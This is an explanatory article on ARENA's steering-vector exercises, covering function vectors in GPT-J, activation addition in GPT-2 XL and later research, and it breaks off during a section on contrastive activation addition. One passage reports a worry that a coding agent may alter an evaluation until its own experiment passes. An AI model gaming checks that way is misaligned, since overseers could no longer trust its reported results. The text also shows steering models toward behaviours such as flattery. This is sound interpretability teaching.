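# Steering vectors and function vectors in the ARENA interpretability exercises

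## What the ARENA exercises are and how they are taught

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations to change what it writes. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training programme in AI safety, and one set of its free exercises teaches students to build these vectors. The set replicates two results from 2023. Eric Todd and colleagues found vectors in the model GPT-J that trigger a task, such as naming the opposite of a word, in a prompt that contains no examples of the task. Alex Turner and colleagues steered another model, GPT-2 XL, towards chosen topics and moods with vectors they made from short prompts. GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are much smaller and older than the models of 2026, but their internals are still convenient to study.

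ARENA teaches in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several AI safety organisations. It planned its ninth round for October and November 2026, with about thirty places. Each round opens with an optional week on neural networks. The next week covers transformers (the type of network behind language models) and their interpretability (the study of what goes on inside them), followed by a week on reinforcement learning and a week on testing models. Participants spend the last week on a small research project. On most days they program in pairs, working through structured exercises with help from teaching assistants. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote or assembled much of the material, some of which descends from an earlier bootcamp called MLAB. Open Philanthropy (2025), in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025*, recommended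 a grant of £817,200 to support the programme. Other groups teach from the same exercises, including AI Safety Montréal, whose free, instructor-led course *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* meets in person on fourteen Saturdays, running to March 2027.

### The ideas the exercises assume

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in GPT-J and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and it revises that list in a series of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in GPT-2 XL. The numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position are its activations there. Each layer reads the running list and adds its own output to it, and researchers call the running list the residual stream. If x is the residual stream at one token as it enters a layer, it leaves the layer as

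x + a + m

where a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text and carries a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer, 448 in total.

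Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add a vector to it too. Steering replaces the stream's value x with x + c·v, where v is the steering vector and c is the coefficient. This happens at a layer called the injection layer, and later layers run as usual on the altered sum.

The exercises also rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt never states that the task is to give opposites. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, "early →", with nothing to indicate the task. If a vector from the first prompt makes the model output "late" for the second, the vector contains some information about the task.

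All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the arrow from the origin to that point has a direction and a length. Suppose that cheerfulness corresponds to an arrow v of length one. The dot product x·v then measures how strongly cheerfulness is present in the activations x. Adding c·v to x raises that measure by exactly c, but whether the model then writes more cheerful text is an empirical question. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, the steering unit of a comparable hands-on course, starts from that question.

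### The four parts of the set

The fullest public outline of this exercise set is in *ARENA in 12 weeks*, an anonymous, unofficial study course. Its unit *Steering & function vectors* lists four parts, starting with tools and ending with experiments.

Students first learn nnsight, a software library for reading and editing a model's activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which Todd co-authored, introduced the library because experiments on the largest models require hardware and engineering that most scientists cannot afford. Students write ordinary Python inside a block called a trace, with instructions such as "save the output of layer 9" or "add this vector to it", and nnsight carries them out while the model processes the prompt. The same code can run on a student's own machine or on the servers of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which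 host large models for researchers.

The second part covers hidden states that encode a task, where a hidden state is the residual stream at a given layer. Students run GPT-J on prompts full of opposites, extract a hidden state, and insert it into a run on a zero-shot prompt. This works to a degree, but the hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that position, not just the task. The third part covers function vectors, which are more specific. Each is the sum of the average outputs of a few chosen attention heads over example prompts for one task.

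In the fourth part, students switch from GPT-J to GPT-2 XL and use Turner's method, activation addition, which makes a steering vector from the activations of one prompt, usually minus those of a contrasting prompt. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) classes function vectors as "bottom-up" because researchers first identify the heads that cause the behaviour. It uses "top-down" for methods that compare activations on contrasting examples without identifying which components are responsible. Activation addition with a pair of prompts is top-down in this sense, so students who finish the set have used both approaches to make the same kind of vector.

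Only the unofficial guide, *Steering & function vectors*, gives hardware requirements. According to the guide, GPT-J takes about 12 GB of memory in bfloat16, a format that uses two bytes for each of the model's six billion weights. A student can run it on a large graphics processor (GPU) or send the work to NDIF, which requires an access key and works only if the model is live that day. GPT-2 XL, used in the fourth part, is smaller, but NDIF does not host it, so it has to fit on the student's own GPU. The guide treats that part as optional.

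### From paper to exercise

For other ARENA sets, McDougall could start from an existing notebook, a document that mixes code with explanation. For this set, he had a demonstration notebook for nnsight's syntax, but for the science he worked through Todd's paper section by section. He was collaborating with some of its authors and could ask them about anything unclear. He learned new nnsight features as the experiments required them. Most of the replication took one intense weekend.

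He wrote notes to himself between the blocks of code, mainly where he was confused, and later polished them into the explanations that students read. Because his position during the replication was close to theirs, he decided what a section should teach by asking what he had needed to know to get through it. He also turned the places where he had got stuck into hints.

One exercise is an example of the conversion. McDougall at first had students extract a vector h in one forward pass (one run of the model over a text) and then patch it into a second forward pass over a different text. He then realised that nnsight could do both in a single pass by running the two prompts through the model together and copying h from one to the other during the run. This confused him, so he drew a diagram to work it out. He kept the two-step version as the first exercise, added a new one in which students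 merge the two steps, and put a tidied copy of the diagram beside it. Students therefore learn the scientific idea, that a vector can carry a task between prompts, before the programming idea, that the transfer needs only one run.

McDougall wants an exercise set to cover an active area of research, teach theory and coding together, and not need excessive computing power. Function vectors were his main example of teaching theory and coding together, because students learn nnsight while they learn the science. He rejected causal tracing, an influential earlier technique for locating where a model stores a fact, partly because research on it had slowed and partly because he expected students to find it unsatisfying, with a lot of careful execution and few new ideas.

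McDougall also wants the end of each section to be satisfying, so each should finish with a plot or some text from a language model, not just a passed test. This is sensible teaching, and steering suits it unusually well because the student adds a vector and sees the model's output turn to weddings. But a striking completion can convince a student of more than it proves. McDougall's newer material partly corrects for this with a 2026 exercise in which students have to find out why a steering experiment failed.

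### What participants report

ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end of each round. The figures below come from its reports on the January–February and May–June 2026 rounds. Skill ratings are averages out of ten.

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability skill, before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
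| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Chose interpretability as favourite part | 15 | 9 |

(A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some behaviour. The summary of the later report gives the final skill rating as 6.4.)

These self-reports cover a whole week of teaching, so they are almost no evidence about the steering exercises in particular. Neither report lists function vectors among the week's topics. The closest topic listed is "inference-time intervention", a related technique. Participants also choose among the later exercise sets. One former participant recalled getting through two of the five large interpretability notebooks on offer, so many of the people in the table may never have opened the steering notebook.

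The drop in estimated self-study time, from 3.5 weeks in ARENA 6.0, is harder to interpret. Better AI tutors or a cohort with more doctoral students could explain it, but ARENA offers no explanation. The later round also taught new interpretability material, and several participants found the week's pace more intense than the rest of the programme. Some reported that they and others got only about halfway through the intended exercises, so they may have missed the GPT-2 XL experiment, which comes last in its set.

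Some people manage to study ARENA alone. Zhang (2026), a software engineer who had begun learning interpretability with an AI tutor, rated the experience 9 out of 10 in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, but found the order of sections confusing and felt isolated. Students working alone can check their answers in another ARENA set, *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab*, by filling in one notebook and comparing it with a second that contains the solutions and expected output.

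### Guided exercises when AI can write the code

By January 2026 a former participant and teaching assistant had published *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, which would replace most of the exercises with an introductory week on research engineering followed by four one-week research sprints. Applicants would already have to know the existing notebooks and pass a test on them. The author objected that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and tests supplied in advance, whereas a researcher has to decide what to test and how. The author also suspected that ARENA served mainly as a signal to other programmes, and cited at least four people who had won places on elite fellowships after ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford.

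That evidence is weak, because good teaching and good selection would both produce it. An ARENA staff member who posts as JamesH made a similar point in reply and conceded that the matter is hard for ARENA to settle too. An unpublished look at borderline applicants found that attending had an effect, but prestige could account for it. JamesH expected sprints to work better than exercises for people who already knew the material, but thought such people were hard to find, since most people struggle to get through the notebooks alone and programmes that teach skills are scarcer than programmes that offer research. Someone who had worked on ARBOx's admissions and evaluation wanted to keep ARENA-style teaching and add sprints after it.

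Another past participant, who had enjoyed ARENA and thought its materials very good, made more damaging criticisms. This person wrote that solving the exercises had not helped them do much better research, that most of the really valuable content would fit into a week, and that coding agents could now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. This is one person's experience, but it bears directly on whether practice on set problems transfers to open ones, which ARENA's surveys do not measure.

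ARENA once told students to work without AI coding assistants because it thought they needed to understand operations such as the exact matrix multiplications inside attention. In February 2026, McDougall now leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He still saw reasons to prefer the notebooks to a paper and a coding agent: their code is already tested, so students don't lose time to broken libraries; the exercises introduce ideas in a workable order; and the text connects each topic to the rest of the field. He also worried that an agent that writes both an experiment and its evaluation may, after a few rounds, alter the evaluation until the experiment passes.

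The first of those reasons will weaken as agents get better at repairing their own code. The last is more durable, because a student who has never seen a steering experiment fail will find it hard to notice when an agent has made a flawed one appear to work.

ARENA has so far kept its format, and planned the ninth round along broadly the same lines as the eighth, with weeks of exercises followed by a single project week. In the steering exercises, adding the vector takes one line of code, which an assistant can write instantly. *Steering & function vectors* treats finding a direction worth adding and choosing where to add it as the hard part, and asks each pair of students to write down the layer, token position and scale before they run anything.

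## Function vectors: extracting a task from examples in GPT-J

The GPT-J exercises follow the order of the original research. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked whether any of the model's activations encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They ran GPT-J on prompts that listed pairs of opposites and ended with a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the last token, where the model is about to answer. They then averaged the recordings over many prompts, which averages out the effects of particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common.

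Next they added this average to the residual stream at the last token of a zero-shot prompt. Adding it at layer 12 made GPT-J produce the right opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore carries some information about the task, but it also carries whatever else the prompts share, such as their layout.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues looked for a purer vector in the attention heads, because only the heads can move information about the task from the examples to the last token.

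Their test uses good prompts, in which the examples are correct and GPT-J gives the right answer, and shuffled prompts, in which each example word has a random partner ("hot → short, tall → late") and there is no consistent rule to infer. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over 100 good prompts for a task. Then they ran GPT-J on a shuffled prompt, swapped in that average for the head's normal output, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. This rise is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

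CIE(j, p) = f(p, with head j's output set to ā(j,t))[y] − f(p)[y]

Here p is a shuffled prompt for task t, y is the correct answer, f(p)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y, and ā(j,t) is head j's average output on good prompts for the task. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of the CIE over the set Pₜ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set T of tasks:

AIE(j) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ CIE(j, p)

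Todd and colleagues scored all 448 heads on 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts for each, and kept the ten heads with the highest AIE. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task:

v(t) = Σⱼ ā(j,t), where j runs over the ten chosen heads

The same ten heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Most of them are in the early-middle layers, and on prompts with examples they attend mainly to the example answers. For most tasks, adding more heads to the sum improved accuracy very little.

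A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are two shuffled antonym prompts and two heads to score:

| Query and correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | With head 1 replaced | With head 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| early → late | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| empty → full | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Head 1 has effects of 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Head 2 has effects of 0.01 and −0.01, which average zero, so it drops out. If head 1 averaged 0.02 on a second task, its AIE over both tasks would be 0.03. (The real values are of this order: the highest AIE in GPT-J is about 0.053.)

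Suppose each vector has three numbers instead of 4,096, and that head 1 and another chosen head have average outputs of (0.2, −0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) on good antonym prompts. The function vector is their sum, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Adding it to a residual stream of (1.0, 0.4, −0.2) gives (1.3, 0.6, 0.3), which the remaining layers then process.

### How well the vector works

Todd and colleagues focused on six tasks: giving opposites, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. They added each function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J, about a third of the way through, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model's most likely next token was the first token of the right answer.

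| Average accuracy over six tasks | Zero-shot prompts | Shuffled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with the layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) alone | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 (70B) with the function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

The layer average is the vector from the first experiment, where its 24.3% score was for antonyms only. It does much better on shuffled prompts than on zero-shot ones, probably because a shuffled prompt still shows the layout and the kind of answer expected. The zero-shot test is therefore harder, since all the information about the task has to come from the vector.

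These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples. The 57.5% is therefore closer to the share of the model's existing ability that the vector recovers than to GPT-J's accuracy on all words. A score of 100% would mean that the vector does as well as ten examples. The filter does not create the effect, because the 5.5% baseline uses the same queries and the results barely changed when Todd and colleagues removed the filter. They also left out tasks that GPT-J does poorly on even with examples, which is reasonable for a method that can only trigger abilities a model already has.

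Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In a related test, zero-shot accuracy ranged from 83.2% for capital cities to 19.7% for past tenses. The average on 34 further tasks was 46.1%, and for a few, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews, the vector had little effect in GPT-J.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions that gave the correct antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. In a similar sentence, it made GPT-J define "marriage" as "divorce". With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued in French, so the vector had captured more than the word-by-word task in its examples.

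### What the vector contains

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation that finds the answer, rather than supplying the answer itself. Part of their evidence is that adding the vector in the early and middle layers raises accuracy sharply, while adding it after about two thirds of the layers does almost nothing. If the vector directly raised the probabilities of the right words, it should work just as well near the end, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. The drop suggests that later layers have to perform some nonlinear computation on the vector. Scale could explain part of the drop, though, since the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer while the vector keeps the same length.

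The antonym task provides an argument that does not depend on scale. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the representation of a word w gave its opposite, w′. Opposites work both ways, so

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

Together these give w + 2v = w, so v must be zero. No fixed offset between words can turn "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big", but a single antonym vector produces opposites in both directions, so something after the injection layer must treat different words differently. Similarly, one "next item" vector made GPT-J output Monday for Sunday and January for December.

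Researchers can convert a function vector directly into word probabilities, as if it were the model's final activation. The top words for the capital-city vector are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. A vector's top words are usually not enough to rebuild a working vector, although for capital cities they account for much of the effect. Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers by constructing new vectors that matched the originals' top 100 words almost perfectly. The antonym copy scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original, and the capital-city copy scored 58.1%, against 83.2%. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens raised the antonym score to 39.6% but lowered the capital-city score to 29.0%. The original vector also favours answers to the particular query. For South Africa, it raised the first token of "Pretoria" far more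 than London or Moscow.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make new ones. Suppose the prompt is a list of countries and the task is to name the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues made a vector for this from three simpler tasks:

last capital = copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

In GPT-J, the composed capital vector scored 0.60. A vector extracted in the usual way from examples of the combined task scored only 0.15, and GPT-J with ten examples in its prompt scored 0.32. But composition failed for translating the last word into French, where the composed vector scored 0.06, the extracted vector 0.16, and GPT-J with ten examples 0.45. These scores cover all queries, without filtering. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing an item from a list and transforming it may be separate mechanisms, each with its own trigger. That would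 explain the success with capitals but not the failure with French. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the composed capital vector scored only 0.37, about half the extracted vector's score.

### Other models and other prompts

Todd and colleagues posted their preprint on the same day as Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson, who had independently found what they called task vectors. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer for a prompt with examples. The experimenter overwrites the zero-shot run's residual stream with this vector instead of adding it, and does not search for particular heads.

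*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compared each vector's zero-shot accuracy on eleven tasks with the same model's accuracy with five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector reached a given share of five-example accuracy.

| | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
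|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues emphasise the 90% column, a strict standard that the original GPT-J result of 57.5% would not meet. The first column is more damaging to function vectors, because with default settings more than half of the combinations failed to recover even half of the five-example accuracy. The second row is generous to them, since it reports the best result from a search over the layer, the number of heads and the coefficient, which someone steering a new model would have to repeat.

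The study also suggests that a handful of heads may not be enough to carry a task. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the capital-city vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation out of English generally needed more heads than translation into it. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear explanation in the models' architecture or training.

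Another alternative to function vectors is the in-context vector, which researchers extract from a model's activations on demonstration prompts without looking for the attention heads responsible. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* tested both methods on two mid-sized models. Da Silva and colleagues report that it found both inconsistent across kinds of task. Two models are too few to establish which method is better in general.

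All of these vectors come from examples, but people usually give a model instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so they replaced the instructions with unrelated text or with instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

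The two methods mostly found different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, only seven matched in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This suggests that the models don't represent "give the opposite" in a single place regardless of how they receive the task. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone. The two may carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector.

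*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors extracted from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those extracted from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. "Concept vectors" from a different set of heads were more stable. A function vector can therefore cause a model to perform a task without being the model's general representation of that task. This fits the French vector in GPT-J, which carried something from its source prompts beyond the intended task.

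### Later work on the heads

Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model predict B by copying it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general. In GPT-J, three of the ten function-vector heads also behaved like induction heads on random repeated text.

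*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads as explanations of in-context learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap. Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling function-vector heads badly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did no more harm than disabling random heads.

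The two camps had partly been measuring different things. The 2022 work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads on this measure in most of the models. They also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed later in training, but never saw a change in the other direction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the heads that produce function vectors may also perform induction, but over abstract variables instead of literal words.

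A function vector averages over many prompts, whereas *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a single prompt forms one. Each example contributes a small task signal, the signals roughly add up, and the model gives more weight to examples that make the task clear. Averaging can hide heads that work against the correct answer. In three small Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) identifies "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Some cancellers supported correct answers in another task, so a head can have a large effect on each task even if its average effect across tasks is close to zero.

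The original method of choosing heads is also slow, because it needs a separate run of the model for every head on every shuffled prompt, or about 200,000 runs for GPT-J. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer backwards through the network and scores all the heads in one pass. A head scores highly if it draws on the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this was about 500 times faster and raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points.

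Pham and colleagues also put each head's average output back at that head's own place in the model instead of adding the outputs together. This raised accuracy by up to 16 points and removed the need to choose an injection layer. Todd and colleagues had tried a close variant in GPT-J and found it about as good as the single vector, so the benefit may depend on the model or on the use of instructions instead of examples. Either way, some of the failures in *Steering off Course* may have come from the method rather than from the lack of a usable task signal.

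The faster method was more accurate when one set of heads had to serve every task. In that setting, tasks such as translation and capitalisation worked only with the heads it selected. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the old scoring method did about as well. The two methods also picked mostly different heads, so a head's high rank under either method does not show that the model depends on it to perform the task.

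## Activation addition: steering GPT-2 XL with a pair of prompts

Activation addition makes a steering vector from two runs of GPT-2 XL, without a search for attention heads. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Others had steered language models by adding vectors, but had found each vector by optimisation. Turner's team computed theirs directly from the model's activations on ordinary text, so they could try a new idea within minutes.

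### The method step by step

1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream as it enters the injection layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, token by token.
4. Multiply the difference by the coefficient.
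5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the result to the residual stream at the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In symbols, the residual stream h at token i becomes

hᵢ + c·(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the stored activations of the two steering prompts and c is the coefficient. Unlike a function vector, this steering vector has a separate list of numbers for each token of the steering prompts.

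To show the arithmetic, Turner and colleagues pretend that the residual stream at each token is one number. They steer the prompt "I love dogs" with the word "wedding" at layer 6, with a coefficient of 1, and for simplicity they subtract nothing. GPT-2 XL's software puts a marker at the start of every text, so "I love dogs" has four tokens and "wedding" has two.

| Before layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
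|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Steered sum | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

A coefficient of 2 would add −20 and 72 instead. The values for "love" and "dogs" stay the same at layer 6, but attention heads in later layers can carry the change to them. The start marker has the same activations in every text because nothing comes before it. Subtracting a second prompt therefore cancels the start marker's entry, −10 − (−10) = 0, so real steering vectors don't change that position.

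The best-known example is "Love" minus "Hate", added at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this pair of completions from 30, mainly because it was striking and had no swearing.

### Why a second prompt helps

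The activations for "Love" encode much more than the word's meaning. They also reflect, for example, that the text has just begun and that its first word is capitalized. The activations for "Hate" share most of this other information, so subtracting them leaves mainly the difference in meaning. When Turner and colleagues added the "Love" activations without subtracting any others, the steered model still produced insults. Subtracting even the activations for a blank space helped.

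The evidence for using a pair of prompts instead of one is limited. In a blind comparison at a coefficient of 5, one reader judged the output from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the output from "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times. The two versions tied on coherence. A member of the team replied that the preference for pairs came from early tests with other prompts, but had no experiment to cite.

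Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) provide better support. They averaged the activations for a target set of texts and subtracted the average over all training text. This produced effective steering vectors without an opposite prompt, which suggests that the subtraction works largely by removing what most activations have in common. The method also suits properties with no natural opposite, such as a genre of fiction.

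### Choosing the layer, position and coefficient

Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6. A more abstract vector for conspiracy theories, made from the prompt "Bush did 9/11 because", worked better at layer 23. There it led GPT-2 XL to write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. They found that settings that worked for one vector often worked for similar ones.

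A coefficient of 10 sounds modest, but it makes a very large change. At layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is roughly as long as the residual stream at the same position. Multiplied by ten, it contributes ten parts to the sum for every one part of the original:

10 / (10 + 1) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so these proportions matter more than the total length. The estimate is rough because it ignores any cancellation between the two vectors, but it implies that activation addition nearly replaces the model's state at the positions it changes. The text probably stays coherent because the vector is added only at the first few tokens.

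Position matters for the same reason. The team added a wedding vector at the front, middle or end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and counted wedding-related words in 100 completions for each. Later positions had a stronger effect, with averages of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 words per completion. But adding the vector at the end made the completions incoherent. The model's most likely next words after "said" included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which would make sense after "wedding" but not after "said". The last position produces the next word directly, so a vector added there leaves the model little chance to fit the new topic into the sentence.

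*Implementing activation steering*, a guide for beginners, instead suggests keeping only the activations of the steering prompt's last token, which avoids the problem of unequal lengths. It then adds this vector at every token of the new text.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The team tested random vectors to see whether the choice of prompts mattered or any large disturbance would have the same effect. A random vector as long as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 barely changed the text. But the anger vector was used at a coefficient of 10, and a random vector of that length did change the output. GPT-2 XL began calling Shrek "she", though the text stayed about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-word probabilities even more than the anger vector did. These results suggest that GPT-2 XL tolerates a lot of noise and that the anger vector's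 direction matters.

Another possible explanation is that activation addition just adds extra words to the prompt. Every token enters the model as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that later layers process. If the explanation were right, adding the embeddings of "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 should also produce angry text, but it had little or no effect. This could be because embeddings are much smaller in magnitude than layer-20 activations. The team partly addressed this by scaling up layer-2 activations about 2.9 times to match. These produced some anger, but less than the layer-20 vector, so the layers in between must add something useful.

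The team's main quantitative test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. They asked GPT-4 to write about trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split the results into sentences, and compared two ways of steering GPT-2 XL towards weddings. The first added a vector for "weddings" minus a space at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1, and the second put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. If the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is below 1, the model predicted the sentences better with steering.

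| Perplexity ratio | Steering vector | Extra word |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector improved predictions of wedding text slightly more than the extra word did, and only the extra word made other text harder to predict. This is good evidence that the vector and the extra word work differently. It is weak evidence about whether steering beats prompting because, as the team acknowledged, anyone who wanted wedding text would write a proper instruction. The figures also exclude the token positions that the vector changes directly, where predictions are distorted.

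Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 300,000 web documents. The vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average, and had a negligible effect on a general-knowledge test of nearly 30,000 sentences.

The clean result depends on the layer, however. Steering brought up weddings most often at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions mentioned them, against about 2% without steering. But adding the vector there, or at any other layer before 9, made the model noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences. Even at layer 16, coefficients above 3 damaged the model, and the team thought that the steering in some of their own showcase examples had probably weakened it.

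In a later version of the preprint, Turner and colleagues tried a harder task, using "Love" minus "Hate" to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The success rate rose from 42% to 67%, but the continuations became less relevant to the reviews, and their perplexity, as scored by another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

### Where it failed

The team published failures alongside the successes, and several remain unexplained:

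- **French.** An hour's search found no vector that made GPT-2 XL speak French. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" led it to write about an animal called an "appelle". A reader later got French-looking nonsense out of the smallest GPT-2 by combining 56 differences between English and partly French text. The team got similar results in GPT-2 XL, which can barely write French anyway, so part of the failure lies with the model.
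- **Capital letters.** "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the lower-case version had little effect at the same coefficient. The lower-case vector was not unusually short, which rules out the most obvious explanation.
- **Large coefficients.** "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000, whereas a wedding vector at 100 reduced the model to fragments.
- **Conditional instructions.** The team tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a scream. They got garbled text about dying.
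- **Changed facts.** "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" led GPT-2 XL to send visitors to the Vatican in one completion and to New Orleans in another. Slightly different wordings worked much less well.

A plausible explanation for the puzzle about large coefficients is that the effect depends mainly on which tokens the vector overwrites. By the calculation above, a coefficient of 100 already makes the vector about 99% of the stream, so raising it to 2,000 changes little. The anger vector covered only "Yesterday" and a comma at the start of a long prompt, but the wedding vector, made from whole sentences, covered most of a short one. The model could do without the first two tokens more easily than without most of the prompt.

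Some successes also failed to carry over to another model. When Turner and colleagues repeated the demonstrations on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the praise and love vectors worked, but the vectors for the Eiffel Tower, for anger, and for stopping the model from talking about people getting hurt did not.

The displayed examples were also selected. Turner and colleagues tried different prompts until they found some that worked, then generated three pairs of completions for each example and chose the pair they found most compelling. This is a reasonable way to show that steering is possible, but it doesn't measure how often a new vector will succeed.

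### Averaging over many pairs

ARENA suggests contrastive activation addition as a follow-up. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, so that the quirks of any one pair would average out. Turner also co-wrote this paper.

Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter stands for an answer that shows the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user, and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

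v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(qᵢ, answer showing the behaviour) − a(qᵢ, opposite answer)]

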